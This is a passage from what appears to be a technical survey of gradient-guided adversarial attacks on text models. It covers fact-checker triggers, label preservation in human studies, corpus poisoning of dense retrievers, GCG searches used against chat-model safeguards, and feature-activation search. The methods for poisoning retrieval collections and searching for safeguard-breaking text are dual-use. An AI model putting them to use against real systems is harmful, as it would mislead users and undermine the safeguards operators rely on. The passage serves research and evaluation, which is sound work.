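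The similarity rating is a crude test of whether a trigger preserves the true label, because two sentences can share nearly all their words, and so look very similar, even when one denies what the other affirms. The original SUPPORTS-to-REFUTES triggers already averaged 4.27 out of 5, and the second objective raised this only to 4.63. Perplexity, the automatic measure of fluency, was no better. It rose only from 12.2 to 12.4 when the original triggers were added to the front of SUPPORTS claims, although most of the resulting sentences can't have been grammatical.

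### Writing whole claims around the triggers

Adding a word to the front of a claim rarely produces a natural sentence, so Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write new claims that contain a trigger. During training, GPT-2 received a FEVER claim, its evidence and five words, one taken from the claim and four chosen at random. It thus learned to pick a word that suited the evidence and ignore the rest.

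For the attack, they replaced the five words with five triggers and had GPT-2 write a claim. Given the evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean, and a list including "foreign", "biggest" and "major", GPT-2 wrote "Cyprus is a major tourist destination". The fact checker got this claim wrong. Because the claim is fluent and the evidence supports it, it is a much better adversarial example than a claim with "nobody" in front.

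Other claims are less convincing. Evidence that Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region led to the claim "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", which is grammatical but makes little sense.

Atanasova and colleagues kept only claims that contained a trigger and seemed to have the intended label, which they checked with a language inference model trained on SNLI. Wallace and colleagues had shown that a single word could make three such models misclassify almost every entailment pair, so this filter may have a weakness similar to the fact checker's.

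People then labelled 312 of the generated claims, half with triggers from each version of the search. Their labels often differed from the intended ones. The F1 score for agreement was 56.6 out of 100 without the similarity objective and 60.7 with it. The fact checker's scores appear to use the human labels, because the number of claims per label no longer matches the 52 that GPT-2 was meant to write for each. If so, these scores measure real errors better than the 0.060 figure.

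#### The stated fall of 23.8%

Atanasova and colleagues report that the fact checker did 38.4% worse on the generated claims without the similarity objective, and 23.8% worse with it. The second figure doesn't follow from their own results. The F1 score on the original claims was 0.866, which gives these falls:

| Search that supplied the triggers | F1 on generated claims | Fall in points | Relative fall | Stated fall |
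|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking objective only | 0.534 | 33.2 | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| With similarity objective | 0.635 | 23.1 | 26.7% | 23.8% |

The first stated figure is the relative fall, apart from a rounding difference. Calculated the same way, the second should be 26.7% rather than 23.8%, which isn't the fall in points either. The 23.8% figure appears in the published conference paper, and *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, repeats it. The error makes the attack look slightly weaker than it was.

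A larger problem is that the test has no control. The fact checker scored 0.866 on claims written by people and lower on claims written by GPT-2. It might also have scored lower if GPT-2 had written claims around random words, so the drop doesn't show how much damage the triggers caused.

Atanasova and colleagues compare their generated claims with adversarial claims that people selected by hand for an earlier FEVER competition. They report F1 scores of 0.600 and 0.644 for the two sets. The order of the figures suggests that the generated claims were harder, but the paper then states that the hand-picked claims were. Either way, the scores differ by less than five points.

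### Fragments of words among the triggers

Some of the trigger lists that Atanasova and colleagues gave to GPT-2 include "altern", "incarn", "phys", "pref" and "applic". These are the beginnings of words such as "alternative" and "incarnation". They appear because the search scores every entry in RoBERTa's vocabulary, which contains pieces of words as well as whole words.

A subword fragment can lower the fact checker's score, but it means nothing to a reader. "Altern" is not a word, and adding it to "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" doesn't make a new claim. If the model then changes its answer, it has reacted to damaged text, which is a much less interesting failure than misjudging a clear claim. An attacker could exclude fragments before the search, as TextGrad does with its candidates.

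The fragments seem to have done little harm to the generated claims. In each printed example whose list includes a fragment, GPT-2 used a different word from the list, such as "already" or "not". But the fragments took up places that whole words could have filled.

### Shallow cues or a correct reading of the claim

There are two main explanations for why negation words work so well against SUPPORTS claims. The model may have learned to associate these words with REFUTES, whatever the evidence. Or it may be correctly classifying a claim that the trigger has changed from true to false.

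There is strong evidence that models learn the first habit from FEVER. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to label claims without seeing any evidence. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. In the training data, 83% of the claims containing "did not" and 86% of those containing "only ever" were labelled REFUTES. Schuster and colleagues trace this to how annotators altered true claims to make false ones. Thorne and colleagues had already noticed in trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not".

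RoBERTa, the model that Atanasova and colleagues attacked, can exploit the same patterns. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.50% accuracy from the claim alone and 88.93% with the evidence, so the evidence helps considerably, but a model can classify many claims correctly without it.

Schuster and colleagues also wrote new claims and evidence so that the wording of a claim no longer predicted its label. For example, they paired "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" with invented evidence that he had played only for the Giants, which makes the claim true. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones, which suggests that the model often relied on the claim's wording even when it had the evidence.

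The trigger results fit neither explanation perfectly. If the model understood negation, a negation word should also turn a refuted claim into a supported one. For example, putting "None" in front of "Frank Sinatra is not a musician" would deny a false claim. But the best triggers from REFUTES to SUPPORTS lowered F1 only from 0.846 to 0.749. The search covered the whole vocabulary, so it would probably have found a negation word that worked in this direction if one existed.

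The triggers lowered F1 on NEI claims only from 0.817 to 0.685, which suggests that the model didn't simply predict REFUTES whenever a negation word appeared. In most cases it seems to have detected that the evidence didn't settle the claim, with or without the trigger.

A model that answers REFUTES whenever the claim contains a negation word and the evidence bears on the claim would produce all three results. It would often be right about a supported claim that the trigger really negates, but for a poor reason. It would be wrong whenever the negation word was a stray addition or the negated claim was true. This explanation is only an inference from average scores, and at least one published example doesn't fit it. GPT-2 generated the claim that Kamala Harris "did not defeat Sanchez", and the fact checker failed to answer REFUTES even though the evidence showed that she had.

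A later dataset, *FEVEROUS* (2021), could help test the explanations because the wording of its claims reveals very little about their labels. A model that saw only the claim reached an accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for always choosing the most common label. If negation triggers worked just as well on a model trained on this dataset, word patterns in the training data could not be the main reason they work. Readers would still have to label the claims with the triggers in place to determine how many of the model's new answers were wrong.

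## Whether human readers still give the original label

Guo and colleagues' examples of successful GBDA attacks include a sentence pair from MNLI. The premise is that pesticide concentrations should not exceed the official water-quality values "where available". The original hypothesis was "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", which the model correctly labelled a contradiction. GBDA changed only one word, replacing "no" with "varying", and the model switched to entailment with 86% confidence.

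The original label, contradiction, no longer holds. The premise implies that at least some limits exist, and the altered hypothesis affirms them instead of denying them. A reader might choose entailment, or neutral because the premise leaves open whether the values vary. Contradiction is hard to defend, so the altered pair is not an adversarial example.

A second pair, with the premise "You're the Desert Ghost", is less clear. The attack changed the hypothesis from "You're a living desert camel" to "You're a living desert animal", and the model's answer went from contradiction (95% confidence) to entailment (51%). Every camel is an animal, so the new claim is weaker and harder to contradict. A reader who imagines a real ghost would still say contradiction, because ghosts aren't alive. If "Desert Ghost" is a nickname, neutral is also possible. Neither reading supports entailment, so the model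 is probably wrong even if the true label has changed. In a task with only two labels, by contrast, a model that was right before the attack would still be right if both the true label and its answer flipped.

Guo and colleagues say that their changes preserve most of the meaning, and note that "animal" and "varying" are the same part of speech as the words they replaced. Matching the part of speech helps keep the text grammatical, but it doesn't ensure that readers will still give the original label.

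### Meaning before and after translation

A translation has no class label, so attacks on translation models need another test of success. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) propose that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of its translation. If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", the translation should change too, so that change is not a model error.

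Their score has two parts. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let A be the similarity between the model's translation and a reference translation before the attack, and B the same after it. Then

d = (A − B)/A, or 0 if the translation did not get worse

success = s + d

If A is 0.60 and B is 0.42, the translation has lost 30% of its score, so d = 0.30. With a source similarity of 0.80, the sum is 1.10. A sum above 1 means the attack damaged the translation more than the source. Michel and colleagues use the relative fall because some language pairs are easier to translate and so start with higher scores.

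They tested gradient-based word substitution, using HotFlip's swap score to replace three words per sentence. They ran it without limits and with each of two constraints:

- **Nearest neighbours:** the new word must be one of the ten closest to the old one in embedding space.
- **Character swaps:** the new word must be a misspelling made by exchanging neighbouring letters inside the old word, and must not be in the vocabulary. If no exchange works, the attack repeats the last letter.

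For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"), and the nearest-neighbour version replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). The character swap produced "Puorquoi", the only one of the three changes that leaves the question recognisable.

To choose an automatic measure of similarity, Michel and colleagues had annotators rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning or a meaningless sentence) to 5 (same meaning and both sentences well formed). A rating of 4 allowed unnatural expressions. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The annotators also rated 1,200 pairs of English translations.

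The researchers then compared the ratings with BLEU, METEOR, which also matches word stems and synonyms, and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. For French, the correlations were 0.415 for BLEU, 0.440 for METEOR and 0.586 for chrF. For English, they were 0.357, 0.478 and 0.497, and the difference between METEOR and chrF was not statistically significant. Michel and colleagues therefore prefer chrF, which also needs no language-specific dictionary and gives partial credit for inflected or misspelled words. It is still a rough guide, since a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

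The table shows the French–English results for two of their models, on a scale where success means a sum above 100:

| Model | Constraint | Source similarity (chrF) | Relative fall in translation score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM | None | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| | Nearest neighbours | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| | Character swaps | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |
| Subword transformer | None | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
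| | Nearest neighbours | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
| | Character swaps | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

Character swaps were the only version to succeed on average for every model and language pair. chrF favours them because swapping two letters leaves most of a sentence's character sequences intact. When Michel and colleagues measured source similarity with METEOR, nearest neighbours scored higher than character swaps for Czech and German. The results for the subword models include any effects of retokenisation.

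### Reviews altered by nine attacks

Most papers that introduce an attack test it on few or no human readers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge more than 3,000 original and altered texts. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, and the altered ones had all fooled a DistilBERT classifier. Participants labelled each text positive or negative without seeing its original or altered counterpart.

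They gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts but only 71.86% of the altered ones. The results differed greatly between attacks. The last column gives the share of altered texts in which participants, now shown the original as well, said the attack had introduced grammar errors:

| Attack | How it works | Original label kept | Grammar errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 29.0% |
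| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 16.4% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 39.1% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 55.4% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 48.0% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 34.5% |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 50.5% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 43.9% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 47.0% |

Readers gave the original label to reviews altered by BAE and CLARE close to 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. They may have been unable to tell what the reviewer thought, or about half the reviews may have clearly changed sentiment. For the last four attacks in the table, the rate did not differ significantly from that for the original reviews.

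The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the original label. This makes sense for sentiment, where changing one adjective can reverse the meaning of a short review. Many attacks limit the number of changed words, so this limit does little to preserve the label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe none of the nine attacks as gradient-based. They left out HotFlip because the TextAttack version did not work with their BERT-type models. Their percentages may not hold for gradient attacks, which search differently and often allow different replacements.

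Results of human checks on gradient attacks vary widely. On news topics, the misspellings produced by HotFlip and CWBA lowered readers' accuracy by less than ten points. The two attacks that replaced words in film reviews did worse, with readers giving the original label to 68% of Yuan and colleagues' altered texts and 43.5% of Hou and colleagues'. Both attacks, like BAE and CLARE, take their replacements from a masked language model, which picks words that fit the sentence, and words with the opposite meaning often fit very well. The source of the replacement words may therefore matter more than whether the attack uses gradients, although no study here varied only one of the two.

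Xu and colleagues compared gradient-based and black-box attacks on the same classifier. For each of HotFlip, TYC and TextFooler, they showed readers 50 altered Yelp reviews from a weak version of the attack and 50 from a strong one. HotFlip, which uses gradients, and TextFooler, which doesn't, both preserved sentiment better than TYC, so gradient access did not distinguish the better attacks from the worse one. Xu and colleagues conclude that all three "cheat" to some extent by reversing the sentiment. They also say attacks preserve sentiment less well as they get stronger, but they observed the opposite for HotFlip and TextFooler.

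### Sentiment and abuse in TCAB

The Text Classification Attack Benchmark (*TCAB*; Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) allows a comparison between tasks. It contains about 1.5 million texts with which twelve attacks fooled BERT, RoBERTa or XLNet. In one, the IGA attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier's answer changed from negative to positive, which is correct for the new sentence. IGA does not use gradients, but a gradient-based attack could also change a text's correct label in this way.

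Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts on a scale from 1 to 5, from negative to positive or from harmless to toxic. Asthana and colleagues compared the median rating with the original label:

| Task | Dataset | Original label kept, all attacks | Original label kept, HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Climate Change tweets | 48.3% | 54% |
| | IMDb | 52.4% | 45% |
| | SST-2 | 50.7% | 51% |
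| Abuse | Wikipedia comments | 81.2% | 83% |
| | Hatebase tweets | 80.7% | 77% |
| | Civil Comments | 81.3% | 81% |

HotFlip, one of two white-box attacks in the collection, is close to the average. The task makes a much larger difference. Abusive comments often contain several insults, so readers can still label a comment abusive after an attack removes one. In one example, an attack changed "moron" to "moon", but the commenter went on to call the reader a fool with no brains.

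The half of sentiment texts that lost their label include texts that readers found neutral or unclear, as well as texts that switched sentiment, because a median rating of exactly 3 counted as a loss for both positive and negative texts. Asthana and colleagues publish ratings only for altered texts, so the disagreements readers would have had with the original texts' labels can't be subtracted. Counting a median of 3 as a loss may partly explain why IGA kept only 62% of labels on SST-2 in their study but 87.5% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where readers had to choose between positive and negative.

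### Correcting a success rate

An attack's success rate normally counts every text that changes the model's answer from right to wrong according to the original label. To find the share of valid successes, multiply that rate by the share of successful texts that keep their label:

valid success rate = success rate × share of successes that keep their label

If 90% of texts fool the model and human readers still give 72% of those the original label, the valid rate is 0.90 × 0.72 = 0.648, or about 65%. Out of every 100 texts attacked, 90 count as successes in the usual sense, but human readers no longer give the original label to about 25 of those.

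This correction can change which attack looks stronger. An attack that fools the model on 75% of texts but preserves 95% of the labels has a valid rate of 71%, higher than the 65% above. Yuan and colleagues' attack on BERT has 97% success and 68% agreement, so its valid rate is about 66%.

The readers must see a random sample of texts from successful attacks, since failed attacks often leave a text almost unchanged. The sample also needs to be large enough. If 72 out of 100 texts keep their label, the 95% margin of error is about nine points, so the valid rate could be from 63% to 81%.

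Readers also disagree with the labels of unaltered texts, and the simple formula blames the attack for these disagreements. With two labels, a rough correction is possible. Let r be the share of originals to which readers give the dataset's label, a the share of altered texts to which they give it, and v the unknown share of altered texts whose true label survived. Readers agree with the old label when it survived and they judge correctly, or when it flipped and they misjudge:

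a = v·r + (1 − v)(1 − r)

v = (a + r − 1)/(2r − 1)

The averages from Dyrmishi and colleagues are r = 0.8878 and a = 0.7186, so v is about 0.78. In the example with 90% success, the valid rate would then be about 70% instead of 65%. The calculation assumes that readers judge altered texts as reliably as originals, which is doubtful because participants rated the altered texts 2.60 out of 4 for clarity on average, compared with 3.44 for the originals.

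### What similarity scores miss

Human checks are slow and expensive, so many studies rely on automatic similarity scores. Guo and colleagues report an average cosine similarity above 0.8 for most of GBDA's results, using sentence vectors from a neural network. A high average can't show that human readers would still give the texts their original labels.

GBDA's similarity loss penalises some reversals of meaning only lightly, because common tokens such as "no" have low weights. As an invented example, suppose that "no" has a weight of 0.02 and "pesticide" a weight of 0.25, and that replacing either one lowers its best-match similarity from 1 to 0.5. Ignoring small changes in the other matches, the loss rises by 0.01 for "no" and 0.125 for "pesticide". A search can therefore change the word that decides the label with a much smaller penalty than it would incur by changing the topic.

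Swapping in an antonym can also reverse the meaning of a text and still pass a similarity check. In one TCAB review, BAE changed "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole" to "satisfied with the movie as a whole". In another, it changed "never manages" to "still manages". BAE accepts a replacement only if the sentence vectors remain similar, and both changes passed this test. A character-based score such as chrF would also fall only slightly after the first change, which removes three letters from a long sentence. The negation triggers for fact checkers also received high similarity ratings, although many reversed the claim.

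Similarity scores can still help researchers discard texts that have drifted far from the original. Xu and colleagues found that similarity between sentence vectors generally matched readers' judgments of whether one text paraphrased another. BLEU was less reliable, since Yelp reviews altered with HotFlip scored highly even though readers considered them poor paraphrases.

### What fluency scores miss

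Both "amateurish" and "enthusiastic" fit naturally after "the acting is", so a fluency score can't detect that replacing the first with the second reverses the review. Readers' judgements of grammar also can't show whether a text has kept its label. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, CLARE added grammar errors to the fewest texts but tied for last at keeping labels. TextFooler added errors to half its texts, yet readers still gave the original label to 85.9% of its texts.

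Automatic scores may not measure fluency well. Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. They switched to sentence probabilities from another language model, which matched readers' judgments more closely. In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while participants said the attacks had introduced errors in 40.6%.

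Dyrmishi and colleagues may have reversed the answers to their question about grammar errors. They report that participants suspected a computer had altered 73.0% of the texts without grammar errors but only 44.6% of those with errors. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected grammar rules, so "no" meant that it contained errors. A reversal would also explain why BERT-Attack appears to have the fewest errors when participants read its texts alone but the most when they compare them with the originals.

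### When noisy texts are still useful

A noisy text still reveals a fault in the model if readers can recover the original label, however odd the text looks. If the text has become meaningless, it has no correct label, so the model cannot misclassify it. High confidence on a meaningless text may still be a fault, but it is a different one from misclassifying a clear sentence.

In attacks on real systems, the importance of human judgement depends on who receives the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that hate speech that no longer seems hateful, or a phishing email in strange English, fails even if it gets past a filter. They make an exception for systems that don't involve or affect people. Naturalness matters as well as the label. Participants suspected alteration in 60.33% of the altered texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

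Texts whose true label has changed under attack are also useful for training attack detectors, because the true label doesn't matter for that task. Asthana and colleagues deliberately kept such texts, since their main aim was to identify which attack, if any, had produced a text. Their best detectors distinguished altered from unaltered texts with an average accuracy of 91% to 93%, depending on the model under attack.

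Whether readers would still give the original label matters in training, because a changed text with its old label can teach the model a wrong answer. When Michel and colleagues trained their French–English LSTM entirely on sentences altered by the unconstrained attack, its chrF score on ordinary sentences fell from 55.67 to 53.39. Training on character swaps instead left the score almost unchanged, at 55.60. An equal mix of original sentences and sentences altered by the unconstrained attack prevented most of the loss, but did not make the model more robust to character swaps. Training on character swaps did make it more robust, but the test used the same kind of attack, which gave that training an advantage.

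Noisy texts are least suitable for comparing the robustness of models. If one model changes its answer because "varying assigned value" no longer denies that limits exist, while another still answers "contradiction", scoring against the original label makes the first model appear less robust even though its answer is correct.

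## Gradient-guided token search in retrieval and large language models

HotFlip's swap score is much better for shortlisting tokens than for picking the best one. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, a study of attacks on search systems, compared the score's ranking of tokens with their actual effects. The top-scoring token was the best choice only 9% of the time, but the best choice was among the ten top-scoring tokens 58% of the time. A random list of ten from a vocabulary of 30,000 would include it about 0.03% of the time. Attackers can therefore use the score to shortlist tokens, then run the model on each one to choose among them.

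### Why a first-order estimate errs

The score treats the loss as a straight line, but the loss of a real network is curved. If d is the difference between the new and the old embedding, the change in loss is

J(e + d) − J(e) = g · d + ½ dᵀHd + …

Here g is the gradient, H contains the rates at which the gradient changes, and the dots stand for further terms. HotFlip uses only g · d. Ignoring the other terms does little harm in an image attack, because the attacker can take a shorter step. Halving d halves g · d but divides the curvature term, which contains H, by four. The length of a token swap is fixed by the distance between the two embeddings, so the attacker can't shrink the error this way.

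The error can change which swap looks best. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the loss and has two possible swaps, with the same curvature of 0.4 in both directions and no further terms. The numbers are invented:

| Swap | Length | Slope per unit of length | Estimated change in loss | Curvature term | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

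The estimate ranks A above B, although B lowers the loss twice as much. The score is the slope multiplied by the length of the swap, so it tends to rank long swaps higher, and these have the largest curvature term.

### AGGD, which searches every position

The attack targeted dense retrievers, which turn each query and each passage into a vector and return the passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's. The attacker adds a passage to the collection, designed to appear in the results for as many queries as possible. The loss is the negative of the passage's average dot product with a set of training queries. There are about 10¹³⁵ possible 30-token passages with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, so the attacker can test only a tiny fraction of them.

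An earlier attack used HotFlip for this search. At each step, it picked one position at random, shortlisted 150 tokens by gradient, ran the retriever with each, and kept the best one if it improved the passage. If none did, the attack could later pick the same position and repeat the same 150 trials.

Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD) spreads the 150 trials across all 30 positions, trying the top five tokens at each and making the best swap. If none of them lowers the loss, it moves on to the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at each position. This avoids repeating trials and removes the random choice of position. In a test on 400 random passages, AGGD's shortlist contained the best candidate more than 85% of the time, and HotFlip's less than 13%. The gap arose because HotFlip searched only one of the 30 positions, not because the gradient was more accurate in AGGD.

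The researchers also tested a random search, which used the same number of trials but drew its candidates from the whole vocabulary. The table gives the share of unseen queries for which a single added passage reached the top 20 in a collection of 10,000. NQ contains questions about Wikipedia, and MS MARCO contains questions about web pages:

| Retriever | NQ: random | NQ: HotFlip | NQ: AGGD | MS MARCO: random | MS MARCO: HotFlip | MS MARCO: AGGD |
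|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% | 66.9% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5% | 58.4% | 63.5% | 14.0% | 22.7% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% | 49.4% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| DPR-mul | 3.7% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| DPR-nq | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 5.2% |

The gradient helps more against some retrievers than others. Testing random tokens already works well against Contriever, but HotFlip's gradient more than doubles the success rate against ANCE on NQ. In one comparison, random search needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30.

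AGGD's advantage over HotFlip is large only for ANCE, at 15 points on NQ and 17 on MS MARCO. (The paper's introduction gives AGGD's MS MARCO result as 65.68%, which is HotFlip's result on NQ.) For the other retrievers, the gap is about five points or less and often smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers also replaced HotFlip with AGGD in an attack on language models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The change in success rate ranged from −2 to +5 points, depending on the model and dataset.

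An adversarial passage can be retrieved for questions outside the subject it was optimised for. One that AGGD built from MS MARCO queries reached Contriever's top 20 for 86.5% of finance questions. With DPR-nq as the retriever, the figure was only 3.4%.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar search to large language models. It changes one position, or "coordinate", at a time. Like the search for universal triggers, it uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then chooses among them by computing the exact loss. The trigger search tests every token on a shortlist, whereas GCG tests a random batch of single-token swaps drawn from the shortlists for all the positions the attacker may change, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. With ten such positions and 512 tokens on each shortlist, there are 5,120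 possible swaps, and a step may test only 32 of them. Researchers often use GCG to attack the safeguards of chat models, but it can search for text that minimises any differentiable loss.

GCG computes its losses on tokens, so it has to deal with candidates that would split differently when someone types them. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual check. The program turns each candidate into text, tokenises that text again and discards the candidate unless

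encode(decode(tokens)) = tokens

For example, Liu and colleagues' misspelling "boslon" would fail the check. The check takes little compute because it doesn't run the language model. If every candidate in a batch fails, GCG keeps them all so that the search can continue, so the check doesn't guarantee a text with the intended tokens. It also rejects some candidates that would have worked anyway, as many of CWBA's misspellings did.

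### ADAPT, which searches for text that activates a feature

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, used token search to learn what kind of text activates particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, rather than to make the model err. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts one of the model's internal vectors into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the vector. A single number often responds to one recognisable pattern. For instance, one is high when the text describes magnets.

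Researchers usually identify such patterns by running the model on a large collection of texts and reading the passages that activate the feature most. This is expensive, and the collection may lack the right examples. It can also mislead if two patterns usually occur together, such as a subject and the language people write about it in. Searching for a text directly avoids these problems. With fᵢ for the feature's activation at the last token, the search looks for

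the text that maximises fᵢ(text)

GCG can do this by using −fᵢ as its loss.

#### How reliable the gradient was

Cardoso and colleagues tested the swap score on 50 features. They took texts from earlier GCG runs and generated 64 new candidates at each stage by sampling from the 1,024 tokens with the best scores. The candidates that improved the text came almost evenly from all parts of this list, so within the list the score barely predicted which swaps would help. But the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because the score occasionally identified an exceptionally good swap.

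They also drew candidates from the tokens that Gemma itself considered likely at each position. Many of these improved the text despite poor swap scores. Those with the very worst scores were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, whose benefit the gradient seems to systematically underestimate. When they instead drew candidates at random from the whole vocabulary, tokens with good scores improved the text more often. This fits the measurements on retrievers, where the gradient was good at narrowing down the vocabulary but poor at choosing among the final few candidates.

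GCG's results also depended on its random choices. Runs that started from the same text typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the strongest activation in the collected texts. A greedy search can get stuck when only a combination of swaps would lower the loss. Starting from text the model had generated worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

#### What ADAPT changes

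ADAPT begins with a beam search that doesn't use gradients. It starts from single tokens, extends them with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the texts that activate the feature most. It also inserts tokens in the middle. If a feature responds to one word, adding tokens only at the end would push that word out of the last position, where ADAPT measures the activation, and the search might repeat the word instead of finding a better context for it.

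The second stage improves ten texts over 25 steps. At each step, ADAPT either makes GCG swaps or takes replacements from the model's own predictions, with equal probability. The predictions include some useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low. ADAPT also divides the texts into three groups and reserves places for the best in each, so that slight variations of one text can't crowd out the others.

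Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 features from six layers of the model, giving each run about 80 seconds. ADAPT found a more strongly activating text than GCG for 70.4% of the features. It also beat BEAST, a beam search that doesn't use gradients, on 84.0%, and EPO, a version of GCG that also optimises fluency, on 78.6%. GCG beat BEAST on only 56.4%, doing better in the early layers but worse in the last ones, so the two approaches seem to fail on different features. ADAPT differs from GCG in its starting texts, replacements and grouping. These comparisons show that the combination works, but they don't separate the effects of each change.

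One experiment used ADAPT to search for texts that activated two features at once. For one feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet" (Stark is the surname of a Marvel character). The rest of the text made little sense, but the phrase clearly reflects both features.

Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged how clearly the texts showed what each of 60 features responds to. They rated ADAPT's texts higher than GCG's. For GCG, stronger activation correlated with clearer texts (0.645), even though the search ignored fluency. Adding a moderate fluency penalty to GCG didn't improve its ratings, and stronger penalties made it harder to activate the features.

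### How exact the gradient has to be

If the exact loss makes the final choice, an approximate gradient may be good enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this by removing the backward pass from GCG. They predict the gradient from h, the numbers in one of the model's middle layers, which the forward pass has already computed:

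ĝ = A h + b

To find A and b, they recorded real gradients during GCG runs on 80 prompts. With random variations, this gave them 16,640 examples, and they fitted the formula to these by linear regression. The attack then computes its swap scores with ĝ instead of g and tests the candidates as before.

With predicted gradients, GCG processed about 1.5 to 3 times as many texts per second as with exact gradients. Across three open models and two benchmarks, its success rate ranged from 0.6 points lower to 9 points higher, with overlapping confidence intervals. Ciosek and colleagues point out that the prediction only has to put enough useful swaps on the shortlists. They applied no extra token filter, so some of the losses may be for token sequences that the written text would not produce when tokenised.

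The predictions were far from exact. In separate tests on embeddings, the cosine similarity between predicted and exact gradients averaged between 0.33 and 0.43 (an angle of about 65 to 71 degrees). The signs of the individual entries agreed 59% to 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Errors of this size can matter more when the attack has no exact test to correct them. Ciosek and colleagues also used predicted gradients to move a text's embeddings by one step of the fast gradient sign method. On one benchmark, this lowered the success rate for all three models, for example from 24.5% to 11.6% for Qwen2.5-3B. But on the other benchmark, a step in proportion to the gradient succeeded more often with the prediction, at 22% instead of 8%. Prediction made the sign method about twelve times faster for the two Qwen models, a much larger gain than for GCG, because GCG still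 has to run the model on every candidate.

The experiment doesn't show how much the predicted gradient contributes to GCG. Its control added random tokens without any search, so it left out the exact test as well as the gradient. Random shortlists with the same exact test, like those in the study of retrievers, would have separated their effects. The method also needs a new predictor whenever the model, the objective or the type of text changes. In one of the embedding experiments, training a predictor took about 3 to 4.5 minutes and saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 texts.

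### HotFlip as protection for a model

A developer can also use token swaps to make text harder to learn from. In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", sometimes without permission. The teacher's reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to its answers, are especially useful for this. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tests ways to alter these traces so that a student learns less from them but the final answers stay correct.

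The HotFlip version estimates how each token swap in a trace would change the student's test loss after training on that trace. It makes the swap with the largest estimated increase and repeats this until it has changed 30 tokens. Because the developer doesn't know who will copy the traces, the gradients come from a stand-in student, Qwen2.5-3B.

The researchers report that this protection had a limited effect. They suspect that 30 swaps are too few, since their other gradient method, which moves embeddings and then rounds them, changed more than 100 tokens per trace on average in the mathematics experiments. The estimate is also less direct than in an ordinary attack, because a swap affects the loss only by changing how the student trains. GCG tests candidates to correct for poor estimates, but an exact test here would require training a student for each candidate.

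Asking a language model to rewrite the traces worked far better. The most effective instruction was to use dense technical language. On GSM8K, a Llama-3.2-3B student scored 57.7% after training on the original traces, but only 8.6% after training on the rewritten ones. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriting also corrected some of its mistakes. The rewriting model in this test was much larger than the teacher. With a rewriting model the same size as the teacher, the student's accuracy still fell to 30.2%.

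### Free tokens and odd text

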